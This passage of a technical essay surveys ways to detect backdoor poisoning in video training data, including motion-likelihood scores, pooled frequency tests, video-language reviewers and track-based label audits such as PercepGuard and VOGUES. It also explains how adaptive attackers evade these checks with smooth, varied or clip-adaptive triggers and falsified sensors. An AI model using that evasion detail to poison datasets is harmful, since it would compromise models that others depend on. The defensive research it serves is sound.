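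A team could estimate the flow with two unrelated methods and check whether the results disagree. Evidence on how well this would work is mixed. Xiao and colleagues found that attacks on one flow estimator were hard to transfer to another, but Koren and colleagues found that their more consistent attacks transferred better. An attacker who knows neither the estimator nor the check would have little reason to build such an attack, so simple frame comparison is still worth running against careless poisoning.

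### Measuring how natural the motion is

Research on AI-generated video offers a different kind of comparison. Ben Hayun, Betser and colleagues (2026), in *Training-free Detection of Generated Videos via Spatial-Temporal Likelihoods*, ask how typical each change between frames is of real video. Their detector, STALL, passes every frame through a general image network, which turns frame t into a list of d numbers, xₜ. It then takes the change to the next frame and scales it to length one:

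vₜ = (xₜ₊₁ − xₜ) / ‖xₜ₊₁ − xₜ‖

From a collection of real videos, STALL has already calculated the average change μ and a matrix W that rescales changes so that ordinary variation is equally large in every direction. The temporal likelihood of the transition is

zₜ = W(vₜ − μ)

ℓₜ = −½(d log 2π + ‖zₜ‖²)

A direction of change that is rare in real video gives a large ‖zₜ‖ and a low likelihood. STALL takes the lowest likelihood in the clip, converts it to a percentile among real videos, and averages it with a similar percentile for the appearance of single frames. Across three collections of generated videos, the combined score had an average AUC of 0.82, compared with 0.64 for the best other detector that needs no training on generated video. STALL took about half a second per 16-frame video.

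STALL wasn't designed to find triggers, but some of its behaviour is predictable. The least likely transition sets the temporal score, so a patch that flashes up once could lower the score of the whole clip. STALL scales every change to length one, so the size of a change doesn't affect the score. An abrupt change in a familiar direction, such as a cut that resembles many other cuts, may therefore go undetected.

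STALL has a clearer gap with frame lag, because it gives exact repeats no temporal score. If two neighbouring frames are identical, computing vₜ would require dividing by zero, so STALL discards the transition. A team should count exact repeats separately.

Compression, blur, cropping and added noise did little to reduce STALL's ability to separate real videos from generated ones, even at high strengths. This helps in its intended use, but blur and compression damage are also natural-artefact triggers, and a score that barely responds to them may fail to reveal them. The experiment doesn't show whether this happens, because it measured how well STALL separated the two groups of videos rather than how far damage lowered a clip's score.

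STALL also needs a lot of clean video. Ben Hayun and colleagues used 33,000 real videos as their reference, and its results were noticeably worse with fewer than 5,000. The source of the reference videos mattered less, at least for the general web video in their tests.

The detector might be most useful when the poisoned clips are themselves generated, since it was built to detect generated video. In *BadVideo*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) attack text-to-video models. They made their poisoned training clips with image and video generators and took the clean clips from a collection of existing videos. In an archive that should contain only camera footage, a synthetic clip would be suspicious whatever its trigger. An AUC of about 0.8 would mean many false alarms, so the score would be better for deciding which clips to review first than for deciding which to delete.

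### Video-language models as reviewers

A video-language model takes a clip and a written question and answers in text. It could in principle check an archive too large for people to watch. Wang and colleagues tried something similar on videos from their backdoored generators, which add unwanted content when the prompt contains a trigger. They spread that content over time so that single frames look harmless.

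In one test, multimodal language models checked the frames for objects that the prompt had not mentioned. They flagged 9 of 50 backdoored videos (18%) and 11 of 50 clean ones (22%), so the check did no better than chance at telling them apart. Generated videos always contain details that the prompt leaves out, so an unmentioned object is a poor sign of tampering.

In another test, they asked four models to look for harmful content. GPT-4o, a general model from OpenAI, detected it in 12% of the videos. When the instructions warned that the content might unfold over time, the rate rose to 52%. A smaller general model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, went from 0% to 12%, and two models specialised in content moderation detected nothing with either instruction. The number of frames also mattered for GPT-4o:

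| Frames shown | Detection rate | Seconds per video |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2.8 |
| 2 | 12% | 4.2 |
| 4 | 20% | 5.0 |
| 8 | 25% | 7.1 |
| 16 | 52% | 12.6 |

At 16 frames, reviewing 10,000 clips one after another would take about 35 hours. More seriously, Wang and colleagues give no false alarm rate for this test, so the 52% could come from a useful reviewer or from one that flags half of all videos regardless of content. The task was also easier than finding most triggers in one respect, because people could see the unwanted content in 80% to 94% of the videos. A pattern that changes pixels by two grey levels would be invisible to a person, and there is no reason to expect a language model to notice it.

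Newer models may still have trouble combining information across frames. In *Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models*, Sethuraman, Khosla and colleagues (2026) tested 12 open and closed models on tasks that people solve with 78% to 100% accuracy. Most models scored below chance on the tasks with a fixed set of answers. In one task, masking left only about 19% of the scene visible in each frame, and the next frames showed the other parts. People pieced the action together with almost no loss of accuracy, but the models' accuracy dropped sharply and stayed between 0% and 12% across several variations of the masking.

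Half of the models were also no better than chance at naming the direction of a camera movement. A reviewer with that weakness would struggle to notice that a patch stays still while the scene moves. None of these tests used poisoned training clips, and models change quickly, so the results justify testing a reviewer before relying on it, but not ruling the method out.

The wording of the prompt could matter as much as the choice of model. Sethuraman and colleagues found that when a prompt contained a false claim about a video, the answers hardly depended on whether the model saw the real video or random noise. A prompt such as "This clip shows a clear road. Is that correct?" risks the same failure. It would be safer to ask what the clip shows, without revealing the label, and have separate software compare the answer with the label. This could catch a clip of a cyclist labelled "clear road"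 even if the model never detects the trigger, but it would not help with clean-label poisoning.

A team can test its reviewer model with little effort by adding repeated frames, fixed patches and false labels to copies of trusted clips, then mixing those copies with unaltered clips. The altered clips show which faults the model can detect, and the unaltered ones give its false alarm rate, which the 52% result doesn't include.

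## Comparing many clips at once

The time-distributed trigger is too faint to show in the warping residual of a single clip. But the attacker has to repeat the trigger in many clips for a model to learn it. When a team averages those clips, much of the scenery cancels out because it differs from clip to clip, while the trigger remains.

*Steganographer Identification* (2019) describes pooled steganalysis, which similarly combines weak evidence from many suspect media files to find hidden messages. *Do GANs leave artificial fingerprints?* (2018) takes pictures from generative adversarial networks, an older kind of image generator, removes the scene content from each, and averages what is left. With only a few pictures, the average is mostly noise, but it settles into a repeating pattern as the number of pictures grows towards 512.

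In *Steganalysis on Digital Watermarking*, Yang, Ci and colleagues (2024) attacked watermarks, faint patterns that mark where an image came from. They estimated the watermark by averaging watermarked images and subtracting an average of unmarked ones. For a watermark called Tree-Ring, subtracting a pattern estimated from 5,000 images cut the detection rate from 100% to 14%, at a false alarm rate of 1%.

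### The square-root calculation

Suppose a team measures one number in every clip, such as the strength of a particular flicker frequency. Among clean clips it has an average μ and a standard deviation σ. The trigger raises it by a standard deviations, and a fraction p of the N clips in a class carry the trigger. The expected class average is then

(1 − p)μ + p(μ + aσ) = μ + paσ

If the clips are independent, the class average has a standard error of about σ/√N. Dividing the shift by the standard error gives

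z = pa√N

With a = 0.2, p = 0.5 and N = 400, z is 0.5 × 0.2 × 20 = 2, and with 1,600 clips it is 4. The same shift is nearly useless for judging single clips. If the measurements follow a bell curve, a threshold that flags 5% of clean clips would catch only 7.4% of poisoned ones.

Lower poisoning rates are expensive to detect, because halving p quadruples the number of clips needed. At a = 0.2, reaching z = 4 takes:

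| Poisoned share of the class | Clips needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1,600 |
| 25% | 6,400 |
| 10% | 40,000 |
| 5% | 160,000 |

These figures hold only if the clean average is known exactly. If a team estimates it from a trusted set the same size as the class, z falls by a factor of √2, from 4 to 2.8.

More clips help detection only if the number of poisoned clips grows too. In the example, 200 of the 400 clips are poisoned. If the class grows to 1,600 clips and the attacker poisons no more, z falls from 2 to 1. An attacker can therefore poison twice as many clips at the same risk of discovery when the class is four times as large. *Information-Theoretic Limits for Steganography in Multimedia* (2021) explains a similar square root law in steganography, where four times as much cover material hides a message only twice as long at the same risk. *A study on the invariance in security whatever the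 dimension of images* (2023) warns that this law is not usable as it stands, because a plain image hides a message much less well than a textured one. The same probably applies to video, where a trigger would produce a larger value of a on an empty motorway than on a crowded street, because the motorway varies less.

In UCF-101, if an attacker moved 1% of every other class into the target class, that class would hold about 264 clips, half of them poisoned, and z would be 1.6 at a = 0.2. At the 20% rate that Li and colleagues used, z would be about 10, but counting the clips under each label would be easier. Zhao and colleagues' clean-label attack poisoned 30 of 101 clips, which gives z ≈ 3a, so the trigger would have to shift the measurement by 1.3 standard deviations for z to reach 4. These values are only illustrative, because none of these papers measured a, and no published test of this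 kind on poisoned video has turned up.

### Testing thousands of frequencies

The team does not know which frequency the attacker chose, so it has to test many. About 4.6% of clean measurements land more than two standard errors from their expected value by chance. Testing 10,000 frequencies would therefore produce about 455 false alarms in a clean class.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the acceptable chance of any false alarm by the number of tests. For an overall chance of 5% and 10,000 tests, each test may raise a false alarm with probability 0.05/10,000, or 0.000005. The table gives the resulting thresholds and the number of clips at which z would equal the threshold with a = 0.2 and p = 0.5. A 32-frame clip at 224 by 224 pixels has about 1.6 million frequency components per colour.

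| Tests | Standard errors required | Clips |
|---|---|---|
| One frequency | 2.0 | 400 |
| 10,000 frequencies | 4.6 | 2,100 |
| Every frequency in one colour | 5.5 | 3,100 |
| Every frequency, in each of 101 classes | 6.3 | 4,000 |

The 1,600 clips that gave z = 4 would no longer be enough. Even with the numbers in the table, the team would have only a 50% chance of success, because the measured average varies by one standard error. For a 90% chance with 10,000 frequencies, the team would need about 3,400 clips.

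Correcting for 160 million tests instead of one raises the number of clips needed only tenfold. Grouping frequencies can reduce that number. At each of ten time settings, Li and colleagues altered 625 of the 50,176 spatial components. If each altered component shifted by *a* standard deviations and all components varied independently, the average over all 50,176 would shift by 625/√50,176 ≈ 2.8 times *a*, measured in its own standard deviations. In real footage, a busy scene raises many frequencies together, so the gain would be smaller.

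### From raw clips to a ranked list

A pooled test could run like this:

1. Align the clips. Use the original timestamps, and bring all clips to the same resolution, colour format and length.
2. Remove as much scene content as possible. *On the detection of synthetic images generated by diffusion models* (2022) does this by denoising each image and keeping the difference between the original and the denoised version. It then averages 1,000 of these differences and looks for peaks in the spectrum.
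3. Transform each clip over time, height and width, so that every component describes one combination of flicker and spatial pattern.
4. For each class and component, subtract the average of trusted clips from the class average, and divide by the standard error.
5. Keep the components that pass the corrected threshold, and rank the clips by how much each contributes to the anomaly.

For the last step, let Xᵢₖ be the value of component k in clip i, and μₖ and σₖ its average and standard deviation among trusted clips. With zₖ as the anomaly that the class showed in that component, a simple ranking score is

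sᵢ = Σ zₖ(Xᵢₖ − μₖ)/σₖ

The sum includes only the components that passed. The team should choose the components using one half of the class and rank the clips in the other half, then swap the halves. Otherwise, clips that happened to help select a component will also get high scores.

A class can clearly fail the test even when the ranking of its clips is poor. If a single component shifts by 0.2 standard deviations, a randomly chosen poisoned clip outranks a randomly chosen clean one only 56% of the time. With 100 independent components that each shift by 0.2, it does so 92% of the time. When the ranking is poor, the team may do better to set aside the whole class, or everything from one supplier, than to delete the top-ranked clips.

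The trusted clips have to be the same kind of video as the clips being checked. *Video as Natural Augmentation* (2026) compared reconstruction noise averaged over 1,000 samples and found a cross-shaped spectrum for videos and a broader spread for images, so a reference set of photographs would make clean video look abnormal.

### How averages can mislead

Frame sampling is probably the biggest obstacle. If a wave repeats every eight frames and one clip starts four frames later than another, the wave is upside down in the second clip and the two cancel when averaged. With random starting points, almost nothing of the wave is left in the average.

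The team could average the power of each component, which ignores where the peaks fall, but this weakens the test severely. Suppose that in clean clips the cosine and sine parts of a component vary independently around zero, each on a bell curve with standard deviation s. The power, which is the sum of their squares, then has a standard deviation of 2s². A trigger that adds 0.2s to the cosine part raises the average power by only (0.2s)² = 0.04s², or 0.02 standard deviations. Detecting that increase would take 100 times as many clips as detecting the shift in the cosine part itself. Working from complete recordings with their original timestamps is better, provided the supplier hasn't cut or resampled them.

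Sampling can also create a pattern in clean footage. *The Rhythm of Generated Video* (2026) examines how many bits a compressed file uses for each frame. Dropping frames from camera clips to match a generator's frame rate created a false peak at one cycle every four frames, so the researchers kept their camera references at the original rate. *VAE Rhythm* (2026) looked for the strongest rhythm in real and generated clips. In one scan, that rhythm repeated every four frames in 68% of clips from Sora, OpenAI's video generator, and in 37% of real clips. A peak in a suspect class is therefore weak evidence of poisoning until the team has looked for it in trusted clips with the same processing history.

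Compression can hide or create peaks in averaged spectra. *Seeing What Matters* (2025) averaged the spectra of 150 videos and found peaks left by video generators. After compression, all the peaks along the time axis disappeared, and strong new ones appeared in both real and synthetic video. Sensor patterns shared by many recordings can also survive averaging.

An attacker can also vary the trigger. If three unrelated patterns share the poisoned clips equally, each one's p falls to a third, and the test needs nine times as many clips. Yang and colleagues saw a comparable effect when they tried to remove watermarks by subtracting an estimated pattern. Afterward, the detector's AUC was below 0.2 when all the images carried the same watermark, but above 0.7 when the collection mixed three. Watermarks that adapt to each image resisted removal. For one, the estimated pattern shrank to zero as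 more images went into the average. A trigger that adapts to each clip could disappear from the average in the same way. It might still increase the variation between clips, so the team should compare the spread of each component as well as its average.

The calculation also assumes independent clips, which an archive cut from long recordings doesn't provide. If each recording supplies n clips whose measurements have a correlation of r, the effective number of clips is

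N / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Suppose 1,600 clips come from 80 recordings, with 20 clips each and a correlation of 0.5 between clips from the same recording. They provide about as much information as 152 independent clips, so a z-score of 4 calculated by assuming independence falls to 1.2 after correction. A team that overlooked the correlation would underestimate the standard error by a factor of 3.2, and a harmless deviation of 1.5 standard errors would look like 4.9. Averaging the clips within each recording and treating recordings as the units avoids this problem.

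Finally, classes differ for reasons unrelated to poisoning. "Cyclist" clips contain more rapid movement than "clear road" clips, so each class needs its own trusted reference. Even then, mislabelled poisoned clips bring the motion of other classes into the target class, and the test may detect that motion instead of the trigger, which would still be a useful warning. *Exposing and Mitigating Temporal Attack in Deepfake Video Detection* (2026) describes how blinking and brief expressions in face videos share frequencies with signs of forgery. Filtering, denoising and re-encoding also change those signs.

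### Frequency tests on poisoned images

The best-known frequency test for backdoors comes from *Rethinking the Backdoor Attacks' Triggers* (Zeng, Park and colleagues, 2021). They averaged the spectra of 10,000 small images and 1,000 larger ones. Clean images were strongest at low frequencies, which represent gradual variation, whereas every trigger they examined added sharp detail at high frequencies. For example, a pasted square has hard edges, and a blended picture creates differences between neighbouring pixels.

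They pooled images only to show the difference. Their detector examines one image at a time and is trained on clean images and copies altered with random blocks, noise, shadows or blends. The training data included none of the triggers used in the test, yet the detector caught 98.5% of the poisoned images on average.

False alarms varied much more. The test sets were half clean and half poisoned, so it is possible to work out the false alarm rate from the reported accuracy and detection rate. These are the results for one nearly invisible trigger:

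| Detector trained on | Tested on | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | 99.99% | 2% |
| German traffic signs | German traffic signs | 100% | 12% |
| CIFAR-10 | German traffic signs | 99.95% | 63% |
| CIFAR-10, then adjusted with 100 clean sign images | German traffic signs | 99.97% | 17% |

A detector that flags almost two-thirds of clean traffic signs is useless for cleaning a driving archive, even if its detection rate is high. Using the 100 clean images helped a lot, but it also cut detection of the blended picture from 96% to 46%.

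Zeng and colleagues then built a smooth trigger without the high-frequency traces. It succeeded 97.25% of the time on CIFAR-10 and lowered the model's clean accuracy by about one percentage point. After further training on examples of this trigger, the detector reached 82.49% accuracy on it and caught 89.37% of other smoothed triggers. This is a reasonable result, but it depends on knowing what kind of trigger to expect.

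Later attacks took the same approach. *Check Your Other Door! Creating Backdoor Attacks in the Frequency Domain* (2021) selects frequencies the model is sensitive to, and proposes two defences that alter the spectrum of incoming images. *Low-Frequency Black-Box Backdoor Attack via Evolutionary Algorithm* (2024) limits how far a poisoned image departs from the original in both pixels and spectrum. *3S-Attack* (2025) describes a defence that clusters the spectra of different images, and presents a trigger designed to escape such checks. A trigger that escapes a detector examining single images may still be caught by a pooled test. A weaker trigger lowers a, but enough clips could make up for that if the attacker repeats the same alteration.

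The closest test on poisoned recordings with a time axis is in *Temporal Poisoning*, which changes the timing of events in event-camera data. Its detector measures the share of a recording's events in each of 16 time steps and compares this profile with the average for clean training data. It also checks how concentrated the events are and whether the whole profile has moved earlier or later. At a 1% false alarm rate, it caught every recording whose events the attack had packed into a burst or moved towards the start, and 93% to 94% of those whose events it had only shifted in time. Spectral signatures, applied to features averaged over time, worked well in only two of the six combinations of dataset and network.

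These retimed recordings differed so much from clean ones that the detector could classify each recording separately. The result supports comparing suspect data with a clean average over time, but the experiment didn't test whether pooling recordings reveals a faint trigger. The researchers chose their measurements to suit these alterations, and they don't claim that the detector would catch an attacker who keeps those measurements normal.

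### DynaCue

*DynaCue* (Chen, 2026) offers a ready-made method for checking whether two groups of videos differ in motion or timing. Chen tested it on edited and generated videos, but not on poisoned training data. A team could use it to compare "clear road" clips from a new supplier with trusted ones.

DynaCue measures sudden changes in optical flow, both in absolute terms and relative to each clip's usual activity. It also records the smallest difference between neighbouring frames, counts freezes, and includes six scores for appearance and motion. To test whether the groups differ, it shuffles the group labels many times and recalculates the result each time. The p-value is the share of label assignments, including the real one, that give a result at least as extreme as the actual result. All frames from a video keep the same label in each shuffle, so they never count as independent evidence.

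In one experiment, Chen froze the picture for 160 milliseconds in some clips of one group, or skipped 240 milliseconds of action. The table shows how often DynaCue found a difference at the 5% level with 40 clips per group:

| Chance of editing each clip | Freeze | Skip |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 12.5% | 6.5% | 6.5% |
| 25% | 16.5% | 14.5% |
| 50% | 61.5% | 31.5% |
| 75% | 97.5% | 72.5% |
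| 100% | 100% | 100% |

With 20 clips per group and a 50% chance of each clip being edited, the test detected freezes only 30.5% of the time and skips only 14.5% of the time. Detection depends on both the number of clips and the share that are edited, as in the square-root calculation. When the chance of editing was 12.5%, the test hardly did better than on unedited clips.

Counting freezes per class would be a sensible first check, because the freeze resembles frame lag, one of Hammoud and colleagues' natural-artefact triggers. A team looking for lag should count repeated frames at the original frame rate. Chen sampled eight frames per second and started every freeze exactly on a sampling point. At that rate, samples from 25-frame-per-second video are about three frames apart, so a lag of two or three frames could fall between them.

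DynaCue seems poorly suited to the time-distributed trigger, because a ripple of two grey levels causes no freeze and little apparent movement. The test also gives no p-value if even one clip lacks measurable motion, which could be a nuisance with fixed cameras. A team that tests 101 classes needs at least 2,020 shuffles, more than the 500 in Chen's editing experiments, because the Bonferroni threshold for 101 classes is about 0.0005 and 500 shuffles cannot give a p-value below 0.002.

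## Checking labels against how objects move

An object's motion can reveal a false label on a genuine recording, even when nothing in the pixels looks unusual. The object's class limits how fast it travels, how its apparent size changes and which paths it is likely to take.

Size and speed are linked by geometry. An object of height H at distance Z appears in the picture with height

h = fH / Z

where f is the camera's focal length in pixels. With f = 1,000, a pedestrian who is 1.7 metres tall and 20 metres away appears 85 pixels tall. If the camera drives towards her at 10 metres per second, she appears 170 pixels tall one second later. A car that travels ahead of the camera at the same speed stays the same size. So if something labelled "pedestrian" keeps its size while the camera drives towards it at 10 metres per second, it must be moving at about 36 km/h, and the label is almost certainly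 wrong.

### PercepGuard

Man, Muller and colleagues (2023) built a detector on this idea, called PercepGuard, and presented it at the USENIX Security conference in *That Person Moves Like A Car*. It protects a vehicle on the road. An attacker might, for example, mount a screen on the back of a car so that the vehicle behind mistakes the car for a person and brakes. PercepGuard works in four steps:

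1. The vehicle's own software detects an object, gives it a class c, and follows it from frame to frame. This produces a track of bounding boxes, the rectangles drawn around the object. Each box b consists of four numbers: the two coordinates of its centre, its height and its width.
2. A recurrent neural network reads the boxes one at a time and updates a running summary g after each, so that gᵢ = R(bᵢ, gᵢ₋₁).
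3. A final layer turns the summary into a probability for each class. The most probable class is c′.
4. Once the track is long enough, PercepGuard raises an alarm if c′ differs from c.

In the paper's illustration, the network gives a track a 78% probability of being a car and 5% of being a person. If the detector had labeled the object a person, PercepGuard would raise an alarm. The network doesn't take the image as input, so the check doesn't depend on how the attacker altered it.

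Man and colleagues trained the network on hand-labelled tracks of about 5,000 bikes, buses, cars, pedestrians and trucks from BDD100K, a collection of US driving videos. They tested it on boxes from an ordinary object detector. Without an attack, the false alarm rate was 5%. It was 8% on videos from the Carla driving simulator, and 17% when they trained on Carla and tested on BDD100K.

The network could decide from five frames. The paper equates this with 0.17 seconds at 30 frames per second, but the test videos ran at five frames per second, so the network saw movement over most of a second. A 32-frame training clip at 25 frames per second lasts 1.3 seconds, just long enough for the same kind of check.

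The main attack used a computed patch to make the detector see a car as a person. PercepGuard caught at least 99.6% of these attacks when the attacker didn't know about it. An adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and tries to distort the boxes as well, did better:

| Adaptive attack | Data | Speed readings used | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch of 20 × 20 pixels | BDD100K | No | 98.7% |
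| Patch of 60 × 60 pixels | BDD100K | No | 85.7% |
| Patch of 60 × 60 pixels | Carla | Yes | 99.4% |
| Same patch, plus a falsified speed sensor | Carla | Yes | 85.3% |
| Same patch, plus falsified speed sensor and lidar | Carla | Yes | 72.7% |
| Pattern over more than half the picture | BDD100K | No | 42.4% |
| Pattern over more than half the picture | Carla | Yes | 96.9% |

The speed readings are the camera vehicle's own speed and the object's speed relative to it. Man and colleagues credit these readings with raising detection from 86% to 99%, but the two results come from different datasets with different classes, so some of the gain may have another cause. The drop in detection when the attacker also falsifies the speed sensor is better evidence that the readings help, since that comparison uses the same data.

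On real roads and in a parking garage, PercepGuard caught 43 of 45 attacks, or 96%. The researchers displayed the attack images with a monitor on the back of a truck or a projector in the following vehicle. PercepGuard caught every attack that used a computed patch. The other attacks used ordinary pictures of people or stop signs. Both misses involved pictures of people, shown while the two vehicles were moving at 2 miles per hour, a normal speed for a pedestrian.

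### Following an object's parts

PercepGuard checks an object's class against its track, so it relies on the track being right. In *VOGUES*, Muller, Man and colleagues (2024) tested it against attacks that shift or suppress the track, and it caught none of them. When an attack moved a vehicle's track 200 pixels sideways, the result looked like an ordinary lane change.

Their own detector, VOGUES, looks for the parts of each object, such as a person's head and limbs or a car's wheels and bumpers. It draws a box around each set of parts and compares that box with the tracked boxes. Two boxes match if the area they share is at least half of the total area they cover. Every object must match exactly one set of parts of the same class. A recurrent network then checks whether the parts move plausibly over time.

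In digital tests, VOGUES caught 99.49% of attacks on pedestrians and 100% of attacks on vehicles. The rates were the same whether the attack moved a track, suppressed all tracks, changed an object's class or deleted the object. The pedestrian test used 19,562 separate images, so that result measures how well parts match boxes and provides little evidence about motion. In physical tests, VOGUES caught every attack on pedestrians and about 91% of attacks on vehicles.

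The false alarm rate was 1.78% for driving and 2.98% for surveillance. The paper also gives an overall rate of 3.29%, which is higher than both, so at least one of the three figures must be wrong. Weighting the driving and surveillance rates by the number of samples gives about 2.3%. The paper also gives conflicting figures for how much stronger adaptive attackers must make their alterations to evade VOGUES, with 49.9% in the results and 30 times in the abstract.

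### Combining several kinds of evidence

A parked car and a standing pedestrian move in the same way, so motion alone sometimes can't settle the class. Yu, Li and colleagues (2024) add other evidence in *PhySense*. Their system estimates a three-dimensional box for each object and scores each possible label roughly as

score = size + surface texture + w₁ · behaviour + w₂ · interactions

The system learns the weights w₁ and w₂ for each label from data. Behaviour covers actions such as turning left, which a network recognises from the object's position, speed, acceleration and size. Interactions link objects in the same scene, and PhySense chooses the combination of labels that best fits the whole scene. If a detector labels a car as a pedestrian, the driver behind still matches the car's speed and keeps a safe distance, which suggests that the object is a car.

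Yu and colleagues report that PhySense detected and corrected over 99% of misclassified objects. They tested it on the nuScenes and KITTI driving datasets, on simulated drives, and on the road with a Tesla Model 3.

A later comparison found lower rates. *Physics-Aware Spatiotemporal Consistency for Transferable Defense of Autonomous Driving Perception* (2026) reports that its method raised the share of corrected labels on nuScenes from 86.5%, apparently the rate for PhySense, to 92.1% and cut processing time from 42 to 19 milliseconds. These lower rates make 99% a poor assumption when planning for new data, but they don't show that either paper's result is wrong, because the attacks differed and researchers testing a rival method may not get the best out of it.

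The 2026 method predicts the class twice, once mainly from appearance and once from motion. It measures the disagreement as TAME energy, using the same formula that AdvIT uses to compare a real clip with a predicted one. Suppose there are two classes, and appearance gives a 90% probability of "car". If motion gives 80%, the energy is about 0.08. If motion gives only 20%, it is about 2.5. If the energy exceeds a threshold of 0.2, the system replaces the appearance label with the motion label.

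The method also separates an object's smooth movement from the jitter of its box. Man and colleagues had noticed in their road tests that patches made the boxes unstable, and the 2026 method treats this instability as evidence of an attack. Without this evidence, the method missed more attacks. Sharp braking by a genuine vehicle could briefly push the energy to or slightly above the threshold, but attacks usually kept it high for many frames. Against the strongest adaptive attack, the share of corrected labels fell to 72.4%.

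### Checking for persistence with lidar

Lidar measures distances with laser pulses and records each scan as a cloud of points. Software can compare these scans to detect fake objects without relying on the object's class. A real car reflects pulses in one scan after another, so its points should match points in earlier scans once the software corrects for movement. A fake object that an attacker injects into one scan has no matching points in earlier scans.

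*Temporal Consistency Checks to Detect LiDAR Spoofing Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2021) applies this reasoning to the motion of whole objects. *ADoPT* (2023) applies it to individual points and reports higher detection and lower false alarm rates than existing methods. *ADoPT* focuses on fake objects that appear in a single scan and leaves removed objects to future work.

The paper suggests handling longer attacks by deleting the fake points from each scan, so that the next scan can be compared with a clean one. Like ADAV, this approach needs a clean starting point, which a poisoned training recording may not provide.

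### Running the check on training labels

These systems all protect perception while a vehicle or camera is in use, and their transfer to poisoned training labels appears to be untested. PercepGuard itself learns from hand-labelled tracks and assumes that they are correct. A team could adapt it as follows:

1. Train track classifiers with the same five-way split as for STRIP, keeping all tracks from one recording in the same part.
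2. For each track, record the probability p that the classifier gives to the written label, and score the track as −log p.
3. Have someone watch the tracks with the highest scores.

A classifier that takes only boxes as input can't learn a trigger hidden in the pixels, so poisoned tracks affect it in the same way as ordinary labelling mistakes. The correct tracks should outweigh them as long as most similar tracks have the right label. Activation clustering lacks this advantage because its features come from a model that may have learned the backdoor.

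The 2026 method would need a larger change. If someone relabels a pedestrian as a car, its appearance and motion both still indicate a pedestrian, so the TAME energy stays low. The team would have to compare each prediction with the written label. Jitter would probably be less useful too, because changing a word in an annotation file doesn't move the boxes.

As with activation clustering, most flags would be false alarms. Suppose 100 of 10,000 tracks have a false label, and the audit flags 99% of the false labels and 5% of the correct ones, rates similar to PercepGuard's results on attacks. It would flag 99 false labels and 495 correct ones, so only 17% of the flagged tracks would be poisoned. Watching 594 tracks is far less work than watching 10,000, and any accidental labeling errors among them are also worth correcting.

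The team can also count flags by labeller or supplier. If 5% of tracks are normally flagged and the tracks are independent, a labeller with 1,000 tracks should have about 50 flags, with a standard deviation of about 7. A count of 90 would be worth investigating, although the labeller may have been given footage of car parks, where vehicles move at walking pace.

### A pedestrian relabelled as a car

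A pedestrian labelled "car" is the easiest case to detect. At 20 metres, with the same camera as before, a pedestrian half a metre wide fills a box 85 pixels tall and 25 wide. The back of a car 1.5 metres high and 1.8 metres wide fills a box 75 pixels tall and 90 wide. Pedestrians also tend to stay near the edge of the road or cross it slowly. A track classifier should therefore give the label "car" a low probability.

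Checking labels against motion would have more trouble with classes that move alike. Man and colleagues argue that cars, buses and trucks can count as one group for safety purposes because they move in similar ways, so swapping those labels may go unnoticed. Motion also can't distinguish a stop sign from a speed limit sign, since both stand still beside the road. Footage from another country can cause false alarms. In the US videos, pedestrians appear more often on the right of the picture, and Man and colleagues advise adjusting a classifier trained on those videos before using it in the UK.

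An attacker who supplies the annotations can redraw the boxes as well as change the labels. Man and colleagues calculated how far they would have to alter 181 sequences of boxes to change the network's answer. In over 87% of cases, the altered boxes overlapped the originals by no more than half. Comparing the annotated boxes with those from a trusted detector run on the same frames should make boxes that far off easy to find.

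The same comparison can expose a false label for a whole clip. If a tracker detects a person on the road in a clip labelled "clear road", the detection contradicts the label even if no one has found the trigger.

### A correctly labelled object with a trigger

Checking labels against motion can't detect an attack that adds a faint pattern to a car and leaves its label and boxes unchanged. The object still looks and moves like a car and is labeled "car", so there is no contradiction to find. A lower threshold or a better track classifier wouldn't help. The clean-label clips in the "clear road" example would pass for the same reason.

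Passing a motion audit is evidence only against false labels, so a team that expects clean-label poisoning has to look for the trigger itself, for instance by comparing neighbouring frames or pooling many clips.

### An object whose annotation is missing

An attacker can also delete an object's annotation so that the model learns to ignore the object when the trigger appears. Man and colleagues state that PercepGuard doesn't apply to removed objects, because an undetected object has no track to classify.

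If the attacker deletes the boxes in only some frames, the track has a gap. Suppose a cyclist's box moves 5 pixels to the right per frame, and the annotations stop at frame 12 with the box centred at pixel 400. If a new track begins at frame 19 near pixel 435, with a box of similar size, it is probably the same cyclist. A reviewer can check whether something hid the cyclist in frames 13 to 18. A parked van would explain the gap, but if the cyclist is in plain view, the missing boxes are suspicious.

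If the attacker deletes an object's boxes from every frame, the annotations contain no gap, and the team needs another source of evidence. VOGUES could help because it can find a set of parts that has no matching box. Muller and colleagues describe a digital deletion test that removes the most confidently detected pedestrian or vehicle from the detector's output, which is the closest of these experiments to a missing annotation. The test didn't involve training data, however. The team would also need a part finder trained on trusted data, because one trained on the suspect archive might have learned to overlook the objects whose boxes the attacker deleted.

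Lidar points can also reveal a solid object where the camera annotations show nothing, provided the attacker hasn't altered both recordings and the two sensors are synchronised. Without lidar, the behaviour of other road users may give a weaker clue. If several cars slow down and steer around an apparently empty patch of road, someone should look at the footage.

Many missing annotations will have nothing to do with poisoning, because labellers often skip objects that are distant, tiny or partly hidden. The team should compare omissions among objects of similar distance and size, and check whether they cluster in one supplier's files or in clips that share an unusual feature.

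## What moving cameras and sensor noise do to these checks

Comparing neighbouring frames works best when a steady camera films a slowly changing scene. It relies on temporal coherence, which Yi, Yang and colleagues (2023) describe in *Temporal Coherent Test-Time Optimization for Robust Video Classification* as the assumption that neighbouring frames contain similar information because the visible world changes smoothly. They note that the speed of change varies within a clip. In their example, a bungee jumper starts in front of a plain blue sky, and the background changes rapidly as the ground gets close. A fixed threshold on frame differences could flag the end of that jump even though the clip is clean.

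Footage from cars and robots is more like the end of the jump. Unless a study is named, the calculations below use plausible values rather than measurements to show the size of each effect.

### Large displacements

Suppose a car drives straight ahead at 15 metres per second (54 km/h), and a lamp post stands 4 metres to the side and 20 metres ahead. If the camera has a focal length of 1,250 pixels, the post's horizontal distance from the centre of the picture is

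x = fX / Z = 1,250 × 4 / 20 = 250 pixels

where X is the distance to the side and Z the distance ahead. At 12 frames per second, the car travels 1.25 metres before the next frame. Z falls to 18.75 metres and x rises to 267, so the post shifts by 17 pixels. At 2 frames per second, the car travels 7.5 metres, x rises to 400, and the post shifts by 150 pixels.

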